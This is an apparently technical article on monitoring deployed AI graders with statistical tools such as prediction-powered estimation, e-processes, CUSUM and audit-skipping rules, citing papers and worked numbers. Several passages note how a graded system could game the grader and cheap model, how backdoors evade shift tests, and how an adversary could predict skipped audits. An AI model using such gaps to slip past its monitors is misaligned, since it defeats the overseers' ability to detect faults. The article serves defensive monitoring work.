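Operators who can afford only 100 audits a day may still be able to run a cheap model over all 10,000 accepted answers. Prediction-powered estimation combines the two sources. Suppose the cheap model flags 775 of the 10,000 answers as probably wrong, or 7.75%. Among the 100 audited answers it flags ten, and the auditors find five errors. The audited sample therefore contains more suspicious-looking answers than the day as a whole, which suggests that 5% is a little too high. The estimate becomes

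audited error rate + *λ* × (flag rate among all answers − flag rate among audited answers),

where *λ* is the weight given to the cheap model. With *λ* = 0 the estimate stays at 5%, and with *λ* = 1 it falls to 2.75%.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average for any *λ* chosen only from earlier data, however bad the cheap model is. This is because a random sample has, on average, the same flag rate as the answers it came from, so the term in brackets averages zero. If the graded system learns to fool both the grader and the cheap model, the flags may not change, but the audits will still find more errors and the estimate will rise.

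But an inaccurate cheap model can make the estimate less precise. Suppose the model flags 60% of the wrong answers that the grader accepts and 5% of the right ones, which gives the flag rate of 7.75%. With *λ* = 1, the variance would be about 40% higher than with audits alone. The best *λ* is about 0.36, which puts the day's estimate at 4.2% and makes the variance a fifth lower than with audits alone, the same reduction as increasing the audits from 100 to 125.

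### Labels, no labels, or both

Zhang and colleagues compared the combined method with a monitor that used only labels and one that used none. At each step the combined monitor received one labelled item and 15 unlabelled ones. In the first test, an image classifier received increasingly noisy pictures, and its average error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only monitor at about step 800. The label-free monitor raised no alarm during the test.

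The second test monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as the questions became harder. Its error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with both sources and step 530 with labels alone. The timing of the alarm depended on the quality of the labelling model. With *λ* fixed at 1, the alarm came at step 528 with the weakest labelling model, almost no gain over labels alone, and at step 461 with GPT-4.1. Adjusting *λ* from past data moved these alarms forward to steps 509 and 450.

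The combination shortened the delay by between a tenth and a fifth in the two main comparisons, which is useful but modest. The standard setting allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, which is high for a grader whose alarm stops a product.

Label-free monitoring is attractive when labels arrive late or never. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues developed an early version in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024). They trained a second model to predict the first model's errors, then used labelled data from before deployment to choose a cut-off that separated large errors from small ones. After deployment, their monitor tracked the share of cases above the cut-off and raised an alarm when it rose too much.

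The false-alarm guarantee depends on how often the second model flags cases whose true error is small. Averaged over time, the share of such cases must not exceed its level before deployment. Amoukou and colleagues found that this condition held in about half of their tests, and where it failed, the excess was often below 0.01. Across many artificial changes to tabular data, their method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. On census data from other US states and later years, it detected 48% of harmful changes, and about 2% of its alarms were false.

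Operators can't check the assumption after deployment without labels. Detection also requires the second model to recognise the new errors, and it may miss the same ones the grader misses, as a second grader might. Amoukou and colleagues tested changes in data, with nothing trying to escape detection, so even the 83% is a poor guide to performance against gaming.

### One monitor or one for each topic

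A fault may affect only one kind of work. If the accepted answers divide equally among ten topics and *q* rises to 15% in one of them, the overall rate rises only from 5% to 6%, which takes about 4,400 audits, or 44 days, to detect. A separate test for that topic needs about 100 audits, or about ten days at ten audits per topic per day, even with its false-alarm allowance cut to a tenth because ten tests share it.

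In a single-author preprint from June 2026, Li tested this with a budgeted monitor for a chat product. A cheap judge scores every response on five criteria, and a strong judge, which Li treats as correct in this part of the work, scores a random sample. The monitor combines the two sets of scores using a prediction-powered method and runs a separate test for each criterion in each of six topics. A call to the cheap judge costs an eighth as much as a call to the strong one, so sampling 20% of responses costs 0.125 + 0.20, or about 33% of the price of sending everything to the strong judge.

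Li then made creative-writing responses less helpful in a way the cheap judge could not detect. Each run contained 1,200 responses, and the fault started at response 300.

| Monitor | Cost relative to full evaluation | Mild fault missed | Severe fault missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 20% sampled | 33% | 100% of runs | 68% |
| By topic, 20% sampled | 33% | 50% | 12% |
| Pooled, 30% sampled | 43% | 100% | 58% |
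| By topic, 30% sampled | 43% | 27% | 5% |

Splitting by topic made the mild fault detectable at about a third of the cost of full evaluation, but it still went undetected in half of the runs. Full evaluation missed it in 2% of runs, with a median detection delay of 327 responses, compared with about 660 for 20% sampling. The faults were artificial, and the severe one was a single very bad response sampled repeatedly, so the comparison between monitors is more informative than the exact percentages.

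Separate tests are less likely than a pooled test to detect a fault that affects every topic equally, because each has fewer audits and a stricter threshold. Operators who don't know which kind of fault to expect can run both kinds of test on the same audits and divide the false-alarm allowance between them.

### Fixed or rising audit rates

Li also tried a sampling rate that starts low and rises towards 100% in any topic where evidence of a fault builds up. On data with no fault, the monitor with a starting rate of 10% cost about 24% as much as full evaluation, compared with 33% for fixed sampling at 20%.

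On the mild fault, the two were nearly tied. The rising rate missed 53% of runs at a cost of 28%, and fixed sampling missed 50% at a cost of 33%. The rising rate was slightly slower, with a median delay of 706 responses. On the severe fault, the rising rate missed 22% of runs and fixed sampling missed 12%. Li notes that the tie on the mild fault fits a theoretical result by Sfyraki and Wang that, in prediction-powered estimation of an average, sampling more where the model is uncertain is no better in the long run than sampling at a fixed rate.

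Gao and colleagues report a clearer benefit from adaptive auditing. They estimated an average human judgement on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. To get an interval 0.10 wide, their method needed about 870 human labels, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. They compared complete methods, so the result does not show how much of the 21% saving came from choosing what to audit. Estimating an average is also a different task from detecting a change.

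Using the cheap judge's scores to decide where to sample worked badly in Li's tests. One such rule sampled most heavily where the cheap score was close to the healthy level, and so many scores were close to it that the cost rose to almost 90% of full evaluation. Another never increased its sampling because the cheap judge's scores were too high to reveal a problem. Li's own rule responds to evidence from the strong judge instead, but it still needs a reasonable starting rate. When it started at 2%, it collected so little evidence that it missed the mild fault in 95% of runs.

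## Testing a grader repeatedly without inflating false alarms

Operators who audit a grader every day will want to check the results every day, or even after every audit. With an ordinary statistical test, these repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. A 5% test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the operators run it once, on a date fixed in advance. If they rerun it after each new audit and act on the first positive result, each rerun adds to that chance.

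The false-alarm rate starts to climb within the first few audits. Suppose the operators check the error count after each audit and raise an alarm if a grader with a 5% error rate would have a 5% or lower chance of making at least that many errors. They would raise an alarm if the first audit found an error, which has a 5% probability, so the first check alone accounts for the entire intended false-alarm rate. They would also raise an alarm at two errors in the first seven audits, because the probability of at least two is 4.4%. By the seventh audit, the chance of a false alarm has reached 8%.

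### How quickly false alarms accumulate

*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) reports that repeating a test at the 5% level at regular intervals, in a trial of two equally good treatments, raises the overall false-alarm rate to 14% after five tests, 19% after ten, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. The rate approaches 100% if the testing never stops. In the running example, 1,000 audits take ten days. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, simulated 100 tests on growing groups of school pupils and found a false-alarm rate of 37.6%.

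The false alarm rate grows slowly because consecutive tests use almost the same data. The test after 101 audits nearly always gives the same result as the test after 100. But the test after 10,000 audits depends almost entirely on data collected since then, so it adds a nearly independent chance of a false alarm. Tests that use only new data accumulate false alarms much faster. For example, the daily rule of ten errors in 100 audits has a 57% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 healthy days.

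Pocock's remedy is to make each test stricter. For an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, each of ten tests must use a significance level of about 1.1%, and each of 20 tests a level of 0.75%. Researchers must decide in advance how many tests to run. That suits a clinical trial, but a deployed grader has no planned last test.

### A comparison on real judge changes

Li measured the problem on a judge model that regularly rescored an anchor set. Three monitors tracked the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels. The first was a z-test, which tests whether an average has moved. Li ran it at the 5% level on a rolling window of recent gaps after every new score, a practice he describes as the industry default. The second was an e-process, a running measure of evidence that operators may check at any time. The third was Page–Hinkley, a method from 1954 that adds up how far the scores stray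 from normal and raises an alarm when the total climbs far enough above its lowest point.

Li ran each monitor on 60 streams from each of two datasets, one of assistant responses and one of summaries.

| Monitor | False alarms when nothing changed (responses / summaries) | Detected a switch to a more lenient Gemini model | Detected a stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |
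| E-process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% |

On the assistant responses, the z-test raised a false alarm before the judge changed in 16 of the 60 streams and detected the change in the other 44. Its median delay after the switch to the lenient model was 130 responses, compared with 498 for the e-process. But a monitor that raises an alarm in most healthy streams will usually raise one soon after a change too, so the shorter delay is not much of an advantage.

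Page–Hinkley is the fairer comparison because Li set its threshold on 60 separate healthy streams, aiming for a 10% false-alarm rate, the same as for the e-process. It kept false alarms low but missed most of the changes that made the grader more lenient. Its calibration also doesn't always carry over to new data. In another experiment, on a cheap judge's scores, Li calibrated Page–Hinkley and another classical detector, Shiryaev–Roberts, for a false-alarm rate of about 10%, but on fresh streams their rates were 11.7% and 26.7%, respectively.

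The e-process's 3% comes from two of 60 streams, so its true rate could be several points higher. The gap between 3% and 75% is far too large to be chance.

### Wald's test when both error rates are known

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the sequential probability ratio test, which researchers can check after every observation. The test multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the observations so far and stops when the product reaches an upper limit, which favours one hypothesis, or a lower limit, which favours the other. Operators of a grader need only the upper limit, because they will keep watching a grader that looks healthy.

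Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. In the running example, the factor of 3 for an audited error adds ln 3 = 1.099 to the log evidence, and the factor of 85/95 for a correct answer subtracts 0.111. To keep the chance of a false alarm over the grader's whole life at 5%, the operators set the limit at a ratio of 20, or 3.00 on the log scale.

The limit of 20 keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below 5%. Every sequence of audit results that reaches the limit is at least 20 times more probable if the grader is compromised than if it is healthy. The total probability of these sequences is at most 100% for a compromised grader, so it is at most 5% for a healthy one. This holds for any number of audits, so the operators can check after each one indefinitely.

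If the grader is compromised from the start, each audit adds on average

0.15 × 1.099 − 0.85 × 0.111 = 0.070.

Reaching 3.00 therefore takes about 43 audits on average, or less than half a day. This estimate ignores overshoot, the amount by which the last error carries the total past the limit. Overshoot is at most 1.099, so the true average is between 43 and 58 audits.

The operators raise an alarm when the number of errors reaches 2.5 plus 9.2% of the number of audits. That means 12 errors in the first 100 audits or 21 in the first 200.

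The test depends on both assumed error rates. If the grader fails but its error rate rises only to 8%, which is below 9.2%, the log evidence falls on average and the test may never raise an alarm. Underestimating the healthy rate weakens the protection against false alarms. If a healthy grader is really wrong on 7% of accepted answers, the limit of 20 guarantees only a lifetime false-alarm rate of at most about 24%.

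The operators can fix the second problem by calculating the likelihood ratio for 15% against 7%. The 5% guarantee then holds for every healthy rate up to 7%, but the average number of audits needed to detect a rise to 15% increases from 43 to 79.

### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

An e-process extends Wald's idea to cases where nobody knows what the error rate will be after a failure. Imagine a bettor who starts with one unit of money and bets that audits will find errors. With a healthy error rate of 5%, a fair bet pays back 20 times the stake if the audit finds an error and nothing if it doesn't. If the bettor stakes a fraction *f* of their wealth, an error multiplies the wealth by 1 + 19*f* and a correct answer multiplies it by 1 − *f*. For a healthy grader, the average multiplier is

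0.05 × (1 + 19*f*) + 0.95 × (1 − *f*) = 1,

whatever the value of *f*. The bettor can't expect to make money from a healthy grader, so a large gain is evidence that the grader is not healthy. Wald's test is the special case in which the bettor always stakes 2/19 of their wealth, or about 10.5%, because the multipliers are then 3 and 85/95.

The bettor's wealth is an **e-process**, meaning that it never falls below zero and its expected value is at most 1 while the grader is healthy. This bound holds even if the operators look at the data to decide when to stop.

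The bound on false alarms comes from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. Suppose the bettor stops betting as soon as their wealth reaches 20. Every bet is fair, so their expected wealth after any number of audits is still 1. Let *P* be the probability that they have reached 20 by then. Their wealth is never negative, because they never stake more than they own, so their expected wealth is at least 20*P*. Since it equals 1, *P* is at most 1/20, or 5%. This bound holds for any number of audits. To keep the lifetime false-alarm rate to at most *α*, the operators raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/*α*.

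### Why each bet may use only past data

The average multiplier is 1 only if the bettor chooses the stake before seeing the audit's result. If they could wait, they could stake 2/19 when the audit found an error and nothing when it didn't. Errors would then triple their wealth and correct answers would leave it unchanged, so the third error would always trigger an alarm. A healthy grader makes its third error after about 60 audits on average.

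Operators can make this mistake without noticing by estimating the current error rate from all the audits so far, then using that estimate in the likelihood ratio for those same audits. If the first audit finds an error, the estimated rate is 100% and the ratio is 1/0.05 = 20, so a single error triggers an alarm.

The bettor may use earlier results in any way, such as staking more after a run of errors or less when the grader seems to be working well. Li's e-process sets each stake from the average size and direction of the earlier gaps. His proof of the false-alarm bound relies on each stake being fixed before the next result, so that the two can't be correlated.

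### When the new error rate is unknown

A single bettor has to guess how bad a compromised grader will be. Operators can avoid that guess by dividing the starting money among several bettors, each of whom assumes a different error rate, and adding up their wealth. Statisticians call this a mixture. Each bettor makes fair bets while the grader is healthy, so the total has an expected value of 1 and the 5% bound still holds.

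Suppose four bettors start with a quarter of a unit each, and their assumed error rates are 7%, 10%, 15% and 30%. The alarm sounds if any one of them multiplies their money by 80, because that bettor then holds 20 units. The table gives the approximate average number of audits needed to trigger the alarm when the grader is compromised from the start, ignoring overshoot.

| True error rate | One bettor assuming 15% | Mixture of four |
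|---|---|---|
| 7% | Usually no alarm | 1,160 |
| 10% | 310 | 210 |
| 15% | 43 | 62 |
| 30% | 12 | 14 |

The mixture is somewhat slower when the single bettor's guess is right, but it can detect small changes that the single bettor would miss. After 12 errors in 100 audits, for example, the single bettor has 30 units and raises an alarm, while the mixture has 18 and needs a 13th error to raise one. Operators can spread the money over more rates, but each bettor then starts with less.

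*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* tested e-processes that mix over unknown effect sizes. On the same schedule of 100 tests, their false-positive rates were about 2%. This was below the allowed 5% partly because the guarantee covers monitoring that never ends, while the simulation stopped at 1,000 pupils per group. The e-processes also had lower power. By 200 pupils per group, they had detected a real effect 17% to 21% of the time, compared with 52% for an ordinary test planned for exactly that group size. The ordinary test can be run only once, while an e-process can continue as more data are collected. The ordinary test is still the better choice for an operator who needs a single answer on a fixed date.

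Mixing is easy with pass-or-fail audits because an error rate fully describes them, but scores on a scale can change in many more ways. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) address this for AI agents, using a verifier that scores each step of a task. They prove that when the alternative is true, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio grows faster on average than that of any other e-process. Computing the ratio requires the exact distribution of scores for both successful and failed tasks, so they estimate it from labelled examples.

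An estimated ratio may not be an e-process, so a limit of 1/*α* no longer guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most *α*. Sadhuka and colleagues instead record the highest value the ratio reaches in each successful task and choose a limit that successful tasks rarely exceed. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, they need at least 59 successful tasks. An agent can complete 59 tasks quickly, but a grader that runs without a planned end would need 59 complete healthy lifetimes. Operators could calibrate on shorter periods, such as a month, but the guarantee would then cover only one month at a time.

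### Detecting a change in behaviour

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He et al., ICLR 2025) uses betting to test whether a model has changed since its owners or a regulator approved it. The test sends the same prompts to the approved and current versions, and a scoring function rates each output from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier batches which scores are more typical of each version, and its output, *φ*, determines the next bet.

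If *b* is the score of the approved version's output and *b*′ is the score of the current version's, the wealth is multiplied by

(1 + *φ*(*b*) − *φ*(*b*′)) / e^*ε*.

Richter and colleagues measure the difference between the versions as the largest average gap between *φ*(*b*) and *φ*(*b*′) that any permitted network could achieve, and *ε* is the largest difference they tolerate. If the difference is at most *ε*, the average multiplier is at most (1 + *ε*)/e^*ε*, which is never more than 1. The wealth is then an e-process, so Ville's inequality limits false alarms for every change within the tolerance.

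To choose the tolerance *ε*, they measured the effect of changes they considered acceptable. For toxicity, they compared Llama 3 8B with itself under different sampling settings, which control how randomly it picks words, and found a distance of 0.0038. With *ε* set to this value, the test detected all five versions of the model that they had trained further on unrelated tasks. With larger tolerances, it detected fewer of them. They also tested models whose safety training they had removed. With no tolerance, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts.

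The tolerance *ε* is harder to set than these results suggest, because the measured distances for two of the altered models kept growing as the researchers used more data, up to the limit of their dataset. A value chosen from a few hundred prompts may therefore not match the difference that a long-running test can find. The evidence on false alarms is thin. Repeating a standard comparison of two distributions gave false alarms in two of 24 runs (8.3%) for two of three models, while the new test gave at most one in 24 (4.2%) for each model.

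Operators could apply the test to a grader by giving the same answers to its approved and current versions and comparing the scores. The answers don't need human labels, so many are available and the test is cheaper than auditing. But an alarm shows only that the scores have changed, and the change could be an improvement. In one of Richter and colleagues' experiments, the current model was a better translator than the approved one, and the test detected the difference within 100 samples in nearly every run.

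A lack of alarms doesn't show that the grader is still correct either. The test compares overall distributions, so opposite errors can cancel, as they do in the signed gap. Richter and colleagues say the test isn't designed to find backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour in rare cases. Like an anchor set, the test can't detect gaming, because gaming doesn't change the grader. An alarm is a good reason to audit more answers, but only those audits can show whether *q* has risen.

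### The cost of starting at launch

The figure of 43 audits assumes that the grader is compromised when monitoring begins. Most graders will work normally for a while first, and Wald's test loses evidence throughout that time. Each healthy audit changes the log evidence on average by

0.05 × 1.099 − 0.95 × 0.111 = −0.051.

After 1,000 healthy audits, or ten days, the total is about −51. If the grader then fails, the total has to rise by 51 to get back to zero and by another 3 to raise an alarm. At 0.070 per audit, this takes about 765 audits, compared with 43 if the test had started at the moment of failure. Over those seven and a half days, the grader accepts about 7,650 more wrong answers than a healthy one would, instead of 430 more.

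The detection delay grows by about 0.72 days for each healthy day. After a healthy year, detection would take about 264 days.

The mixture of four bettors does better because the one who assumes 7% makes small bets and loses little while the grader is healthy. After 1,000 healthy audits, the mixture takes about 240 audits to detect a rise to 15%, and after a healthy year it takes about 40 days. That is still too slow, since the same mixture would need less than a day if started fresh. Restarting the evidence avoids most of this delay, but the 5% limit on false alarms then no longer holds over the grader's whole life.

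## Detecting the moment a grader changes

Wald's test is slow to detect a late failure because it assumes that any failure began at the first audit. Operators need to test whether the grader has changed at any point since launch. Statisticians call this the change-point problem.

Every detection method trades false alarms against detection delay. The standard measure of false alarms is the **average run length**, the expected number of audits before an alarm when nothing has changed. Raising the alarm threshold lengthens both the average run length and the delay, so operators usually choose an acceptable average run length and then look for the method with the shortest delay.

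At 100 audits a day, an average of one year between false alarms means an average run length of 36,500 audits. False alarms arrive roughly at random, so even with this average, the chance of at least one in the first year is about 63%.

### Running CUSUM by hand

The best-known rule is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for factory quality control. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, note that Page wanted a rule that was easy to use and did not set out to prove it optimal. CUSUM adds up the same log likelihood ratios as Wald's test but never lets the total fall below zero:

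*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + *ℓ*ₙ), starting from *W*₀ = 0.

In the running example, *ℓ* is again +1.099 for an error and −0.111 for a correct answer. The table shows ten audits, and its last column is for the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, explained below.

| Audit | Result | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Correct | 0 | 1.7 |
| 3 | Error | 1.10 | 8.1 |
| 4 | Correct | 0.99 | 8.1 |
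| 5 | Correct | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| 6 | Correct | 0.76 | 8.2 |
| 7 | Error | 1.86 | 27.6 |
| 8 | Error | 2.96 | 85.8 |
| 9 | Correct | 2.85 | 77.7 |
| 10 | Error | 3.95 | 236.1 |

The first two correct answers would take the sum below zero, so it stays at zero. Later correct answers reduce it slightly, and each error raises it by 1.10. After ten audits the sum is 3.95, which is the log likelihood ratio for audits 3 to 10. No other starting point gives a larger value, so audit 3 is the best estimate of when the change began.

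Because of the reset, the CUSUM sum is never below zero when the grader fails, even after a healthy year. The sum in Wald's test would be about −1,850 by then and would have to make up that deficit. CUSUM also needs no stored history, since the next value depends only on the current sum and the next audit.

### How long detection takes

*Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) gives a simple rule for setting the threshold. For an average run length of at least *A* audits, operators can raise the alarm when the sum reaches ln *A*, which is about 10.5 for 36,500 audits. A day with 15 errors in 100 audits adds about 7.0 to the sum, so the alarm usually comes on the second day after the failure.

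The delay depends on how much information each audit gives about the change. This is the average value of *ℓ* after the change, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a rise from 5% to 15%, it is 0.0703 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the same average gain per audit as in Wald's test.

Dividing 10.5 by 0.0703 gives a delay of about 150 audits, or a day and a half. In that time the grader accepts about 1,500 more wrong answers than a healthy one would.

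A rise from 5% to 6% is much harder to detect. An error is only 1.2 times as likely after the change, so each error adds 0.182 to the sum, while each correct answer subtracts 0.0106. The sum therefore grows by an average of 0.00099 nats per audit, and detection takes about 10,600 audits, or 106 days. For small rises, the information per audit is roughly proportional to the square of the rise. The smaller failure also produces more extra wrong answers before the alarm, about 10,600 at 100 a day.

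These delays are longer than necessary because the threshold of ln *A* is very cautious. If audits are independent and the healthy rate is exactly 5%, the actual average run length is far above 36,500. Operators who trust those assumptions can simulate a healthy grader and lower the threshold until false alarms occur once a year on average. The table gives approximate results that account for the reset at zero and for overshoot.

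| Rise in wrong answers | Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | 10.5 | 30 years | 140 audits |
| 5% to 15% | 7.1 | 1 year | 93 audits |
| 5% to 6% | 10.5 | More than 1,000 years | 9,600 audits (96 days) |
| 5% to 6% | 3.6 | 1 year | 2,700 audits (27 days) |

Lowering the threshold helps most with the small rise, but it also makes the rule depend on an accurate estimate of the healthy rate. If the healthy rate is really 5.5%, the rule for the small rise would raise a false alarm about every 70 days at a threshold of 3.6 and about every 530 days at 10.5. Soon after launch, few operators know the healthy rate precisely enough to justify the lower threshold.

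CUSUM is also much better than daily error counts at finding small changes. A rule that uses only the latest batch of data, called a Shewhart chart, performs worse because it ignores earlier observations (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*). An alarm set at 13 errors in 100 audits goes off falsely about once in 23 months. On average, it detects a rise to 15% in 1.3 days, about as fast as CUSUM, but takes about 145 days to detect a rise to 6%.

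### The Shiryaev–Roberts rule

CUSUM keeps only the most likely change point. The Shiryaev–Roberts rule, from the 1960s, adds up the likelihood ratios for all of them. Its recursion is

*T*ₙ = (1 + *T*ₙ₋₁) × (likelihood ratio of audit *n*), starting from *T*₀ = 0.

The 1 accounts for the possibility that the change starts with the new audit. In the ten-audit example, CUSUM's 3.95 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 52. *T* is higher, at 236, because several other starting points are almost as plausible as audit 3. The rule is the limit of Shiryaev's Bayesian rule as changes become extremely rare.

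Shiryaev–Roberts raises the alarm when *T* reaches *A*, here 36,500. This threshold is much less conservative than CUSUM's and gives an actual average run length of about 53,000 audits, or a year and a half. Since a sum of positive numbers is never smaller than its largest member, Shiryaev–Roberts never raises the alarm later than CUSUM when both use the same threshold. Its average delay in detecting a rise to 15% is about 110 audits, compared with CUSUM's 140.

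If operators can tune both rules to exactly one false alarm a year, CUSUM is slightly faster at detecting a change that occurs when both statistics are at zero. It takes about 93 audits, while Shiryaev–Roberts takes just over 100.

### In what sense CUSUM is optimal

The delay depends on when the change happens and on the audits just before it. The alarm will come sooner if a few chance errors have already raised the sum to 3. Comparing rules fairly therefore requires a single measure of delay.

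Gary Lorden proposed a worst-case criterion for detection delay in 1971. For each possible change point, it takes the average delay after the least helpful sequence of earlier audits, and then uses the longest of these averages. For CUSUM, the least helpful sequence leaves the sum at zero. Moshe Pollak's 1985 criterion is less pessimistic because it averages over the earlier audits, counting only cases with no alarm before the change, and then takes the worst change point. CUSUM's delay is the same under both criteria.

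Lorden proved that CUSUM is optimal in the limit as false alarms become rare. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that it is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion, meaning that no other rule with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay. Xie and colleagues point out that the exact result applies to a slightly modified CUSUM, which resets a negative sum just before adding the next audit. With a positive threshold, both versions raise the alarm at the same audit.

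CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts are both optimal in the limit under Pollak's criterion. Wang and Xie (2022) add in *Sequential change-point detection* that Shiryaev–Roberts is exactly optimal for another measure, which combines the delays over all possible change points.

The same theory shows that, as false alarms become extremely rare, no rule can have a delay shorter than ln *A* divided by the information per audit. One false alarm a year is not nearly rare enough for this limit to hold for a rise to 6%. The formula gives a delay of 10,600 audits, but the tuned CUSUM needs only 2,700, so the formula is not a true minimum in this case.

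Moustakides' result assumes independent audits and known error rates before and after the change. Wang and Xie warn that CUSUM is no longer optimal when the assumed rates are wrong.

### E-detectors

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) extends both rules to cases where the exact distribution of the data is unknown. The method starts a new e-process at every observation, in case the change begins there, and combines them all into one statistic. Adding the e-processes gives a Shiryaev–Roberts e-detector, and taking the largest gives a CUSUM e-detector.

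The betting story shows why this limits false alarms. Suppose a new bettor arrives before every audit with one unit of money and bets that the grader is compromised. While the grader is healthy, no bet is profitable on average, so the bettors' expected combined wealth at the alarm can't exceed the expected number of audits. If the alarm comes when their combined wealth reaches 36,500, the expected number of audits before a false alarm must be at least 36,500. The richest bettor never has more than all of them together, so the guarantee also holds for the CUSUM version.

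This argument holds even if audit results depend on one another and a healthy grader's error rate varies. For pass-or-fail audits, Shin and colleagues require only that, while the grader is healthy, the chance of an error given everything seen so far never exceeds a ceiling. A grader whose error rate varies between 2% and 5% meets a 5% ceiling, even if each day's rate depends on the day before.

Their limits on the delay need stronger assumptions. If audits after the change are independent and have a constant error rate, the average delay is at most

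(ln *A*)/*D* + *V*/*D*² + 1,

where *D* is the information per audit and *V* is the variance of *ℓ* after the change. For a rise to 15%, this gives 188 audits.

Operators who do not know how bad the failure will be can average several e-detectors, each tuned to a different error rate, and the result is still an e-detector. With the rates of 7%, 10%, 15% and 30% used earlier, each detector gets a quarter of the weight and has to reach 146,000 to trigger the alarm alone. Averaging increases the delay for a rise to 15% by about 20 audits, to about 170. It detects a rise to 7% in about 3,200 audits, or 32 days, while a detector tuned only to 15% usually finds such a rise very slowly.

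Shin and colleagues tested the method on the results of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no game would be won or lost by more than 80 points, and set the average run length to at least 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons. The detector found an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. So the method can work without a model of the scores, but one team with a well-known turning point is weak evidence about typical detection delays.

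Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts version when operators cannot simulate healthy data well enough to lower the CUSUM threshold, which is the case for most new graders.

### When the healthy rate is unknown

These e-detectors still need operators to define in advance which error rates are healthy and which are not. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, July 2026) removes this requirement with a method that checks for a change from one unknown distribution to another, in either direction.

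The method runs a Shiryaev–Roberts detector for every possible constant error rate, testing whether the data fit that rate, and records the smallest of the resulting values. It therefore raises an alarm only when the data are inconsistent with every constant rate. If the error rate rises from 5% to 15%, the audits after the change rule out rates near 5%, and the long record from before the change rules out rates near 15%.

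The method therefore needs a long healthy record. If the grader fails at launch, the method can't detect the failure, because the audits look the same as those of a grader that has always been wrong 15% of the time. For a threshold of 36,500, ruling out a constant 15% error rate takes at least 200 healthy audits, and ruling out a constant 7% rate takes at least 3,100, or a month of audits. Saha and Ramdas prove that the detection delay approaches the best possible when the change comes late enough and false alarms are rare.

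The new method handles a varying healthy rate less well, because its main version assumes that audits are independent and have the same distribution until the change. A grader whose healthy rate varies between 2% and 5% satisfies Shin and colleagues' ceiling but not this assumption. The exact method also needs more computing, because the work for each new audit grows with the number of earlier audits.

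### Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm

Even with a bound on average run length, a healthy grader will almost certainly trigger false alarms if it runs long enough. But the bound limits early ones. Saha and Ramdas show that the chance of a false alarm within *m* audits is at most *m*/*A*, which is 8% for the first 30 days in the running example.

Some operators may want to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Shin and colleagues show how to do this by giving later bettors less money, so that all the bettors who will ever arrive bring at most one unit in total. Their combined wealth is then an e-process, and raising an alarm when it reaches 20 keeps the lifetime chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

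The price is a delay that grows with the age of the stream, because a bettor who arrives late starts with very little. Saha and Ramdas suggest giving the bettor at audit *s* an amount proportional to 1/(*s*(1 + ln *s*)²). With these amounts, the approximate delays for a rise to 15% are:

| Healthy period before the change | Delay with a 5% lifetime limit |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 165 audits |
| 30 days | 230 audits |
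| 1 year | 270 audits |
| 10 years | 310 audits |

With a bound on average run length, the delay stays at about 150 audits however old the grader is. The stricter lifetime guarantee therefore adds little more than a day to the delay after a healthy year. Wald's test has the same lifetime guarantee but would take about 264 days to detect the change, because it counts all the evidence since launch, including the healthy year.

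### Skipping audits while all seems well

Audits are expensive, and most only confirm that the grader still works. Banerjee and Veeravalli designed DE-CuSum, a version of CUSUM that skips some observations when the evidence suggests nothing has changed.

DE-CuSum lets the sum fall below zero. While it is negative, the operators skip audits and add a fixed amount, *μ*, for each one skipped. They resume auditing when the sum returns to zero. Stronger evidence that the grader has not changed pushes the sum further down, so the pause lasts longer.

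In the running example, a correct answer takes the sum from zero to −0.111. If *μ* is 0.056, the operators then skip the next two audits. While the grader is healthy, they carry out only about 52% of the planned audits. After a failure, errors keep the sum above zero, so the operators soon audit at the full rate. The delay in detecting a rise to 15% increases from about 140 planned audits to about 160, which adds a fifth of a day. Skipping the same share of audits at random would increase the delay to about 270 planned audits.

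Banerjee and Veeravalli prove that DE-CuSum raises false alarms no more often than CUSUM with the same threshold, because its sum is never higher. They also prove that the extra delay in detection stays below a constant, however high the threshold. In their simulations with normally distributed data, the extra delay was small when DE-CuSum used half of the observations and about six observations when it used a quarter.

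These gains are larger than those Li found for audit rates that rise with the evidence, but the comparison isn't direct. DE-CuSum uses the exact error rates before and after the change, which operators rarely know. Skipping audits also leaves less data for other purposes, such as estimating the error rate for each topic, and an adversary who could see the audit results could predict when audits will be skipped.

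### Gradual changes

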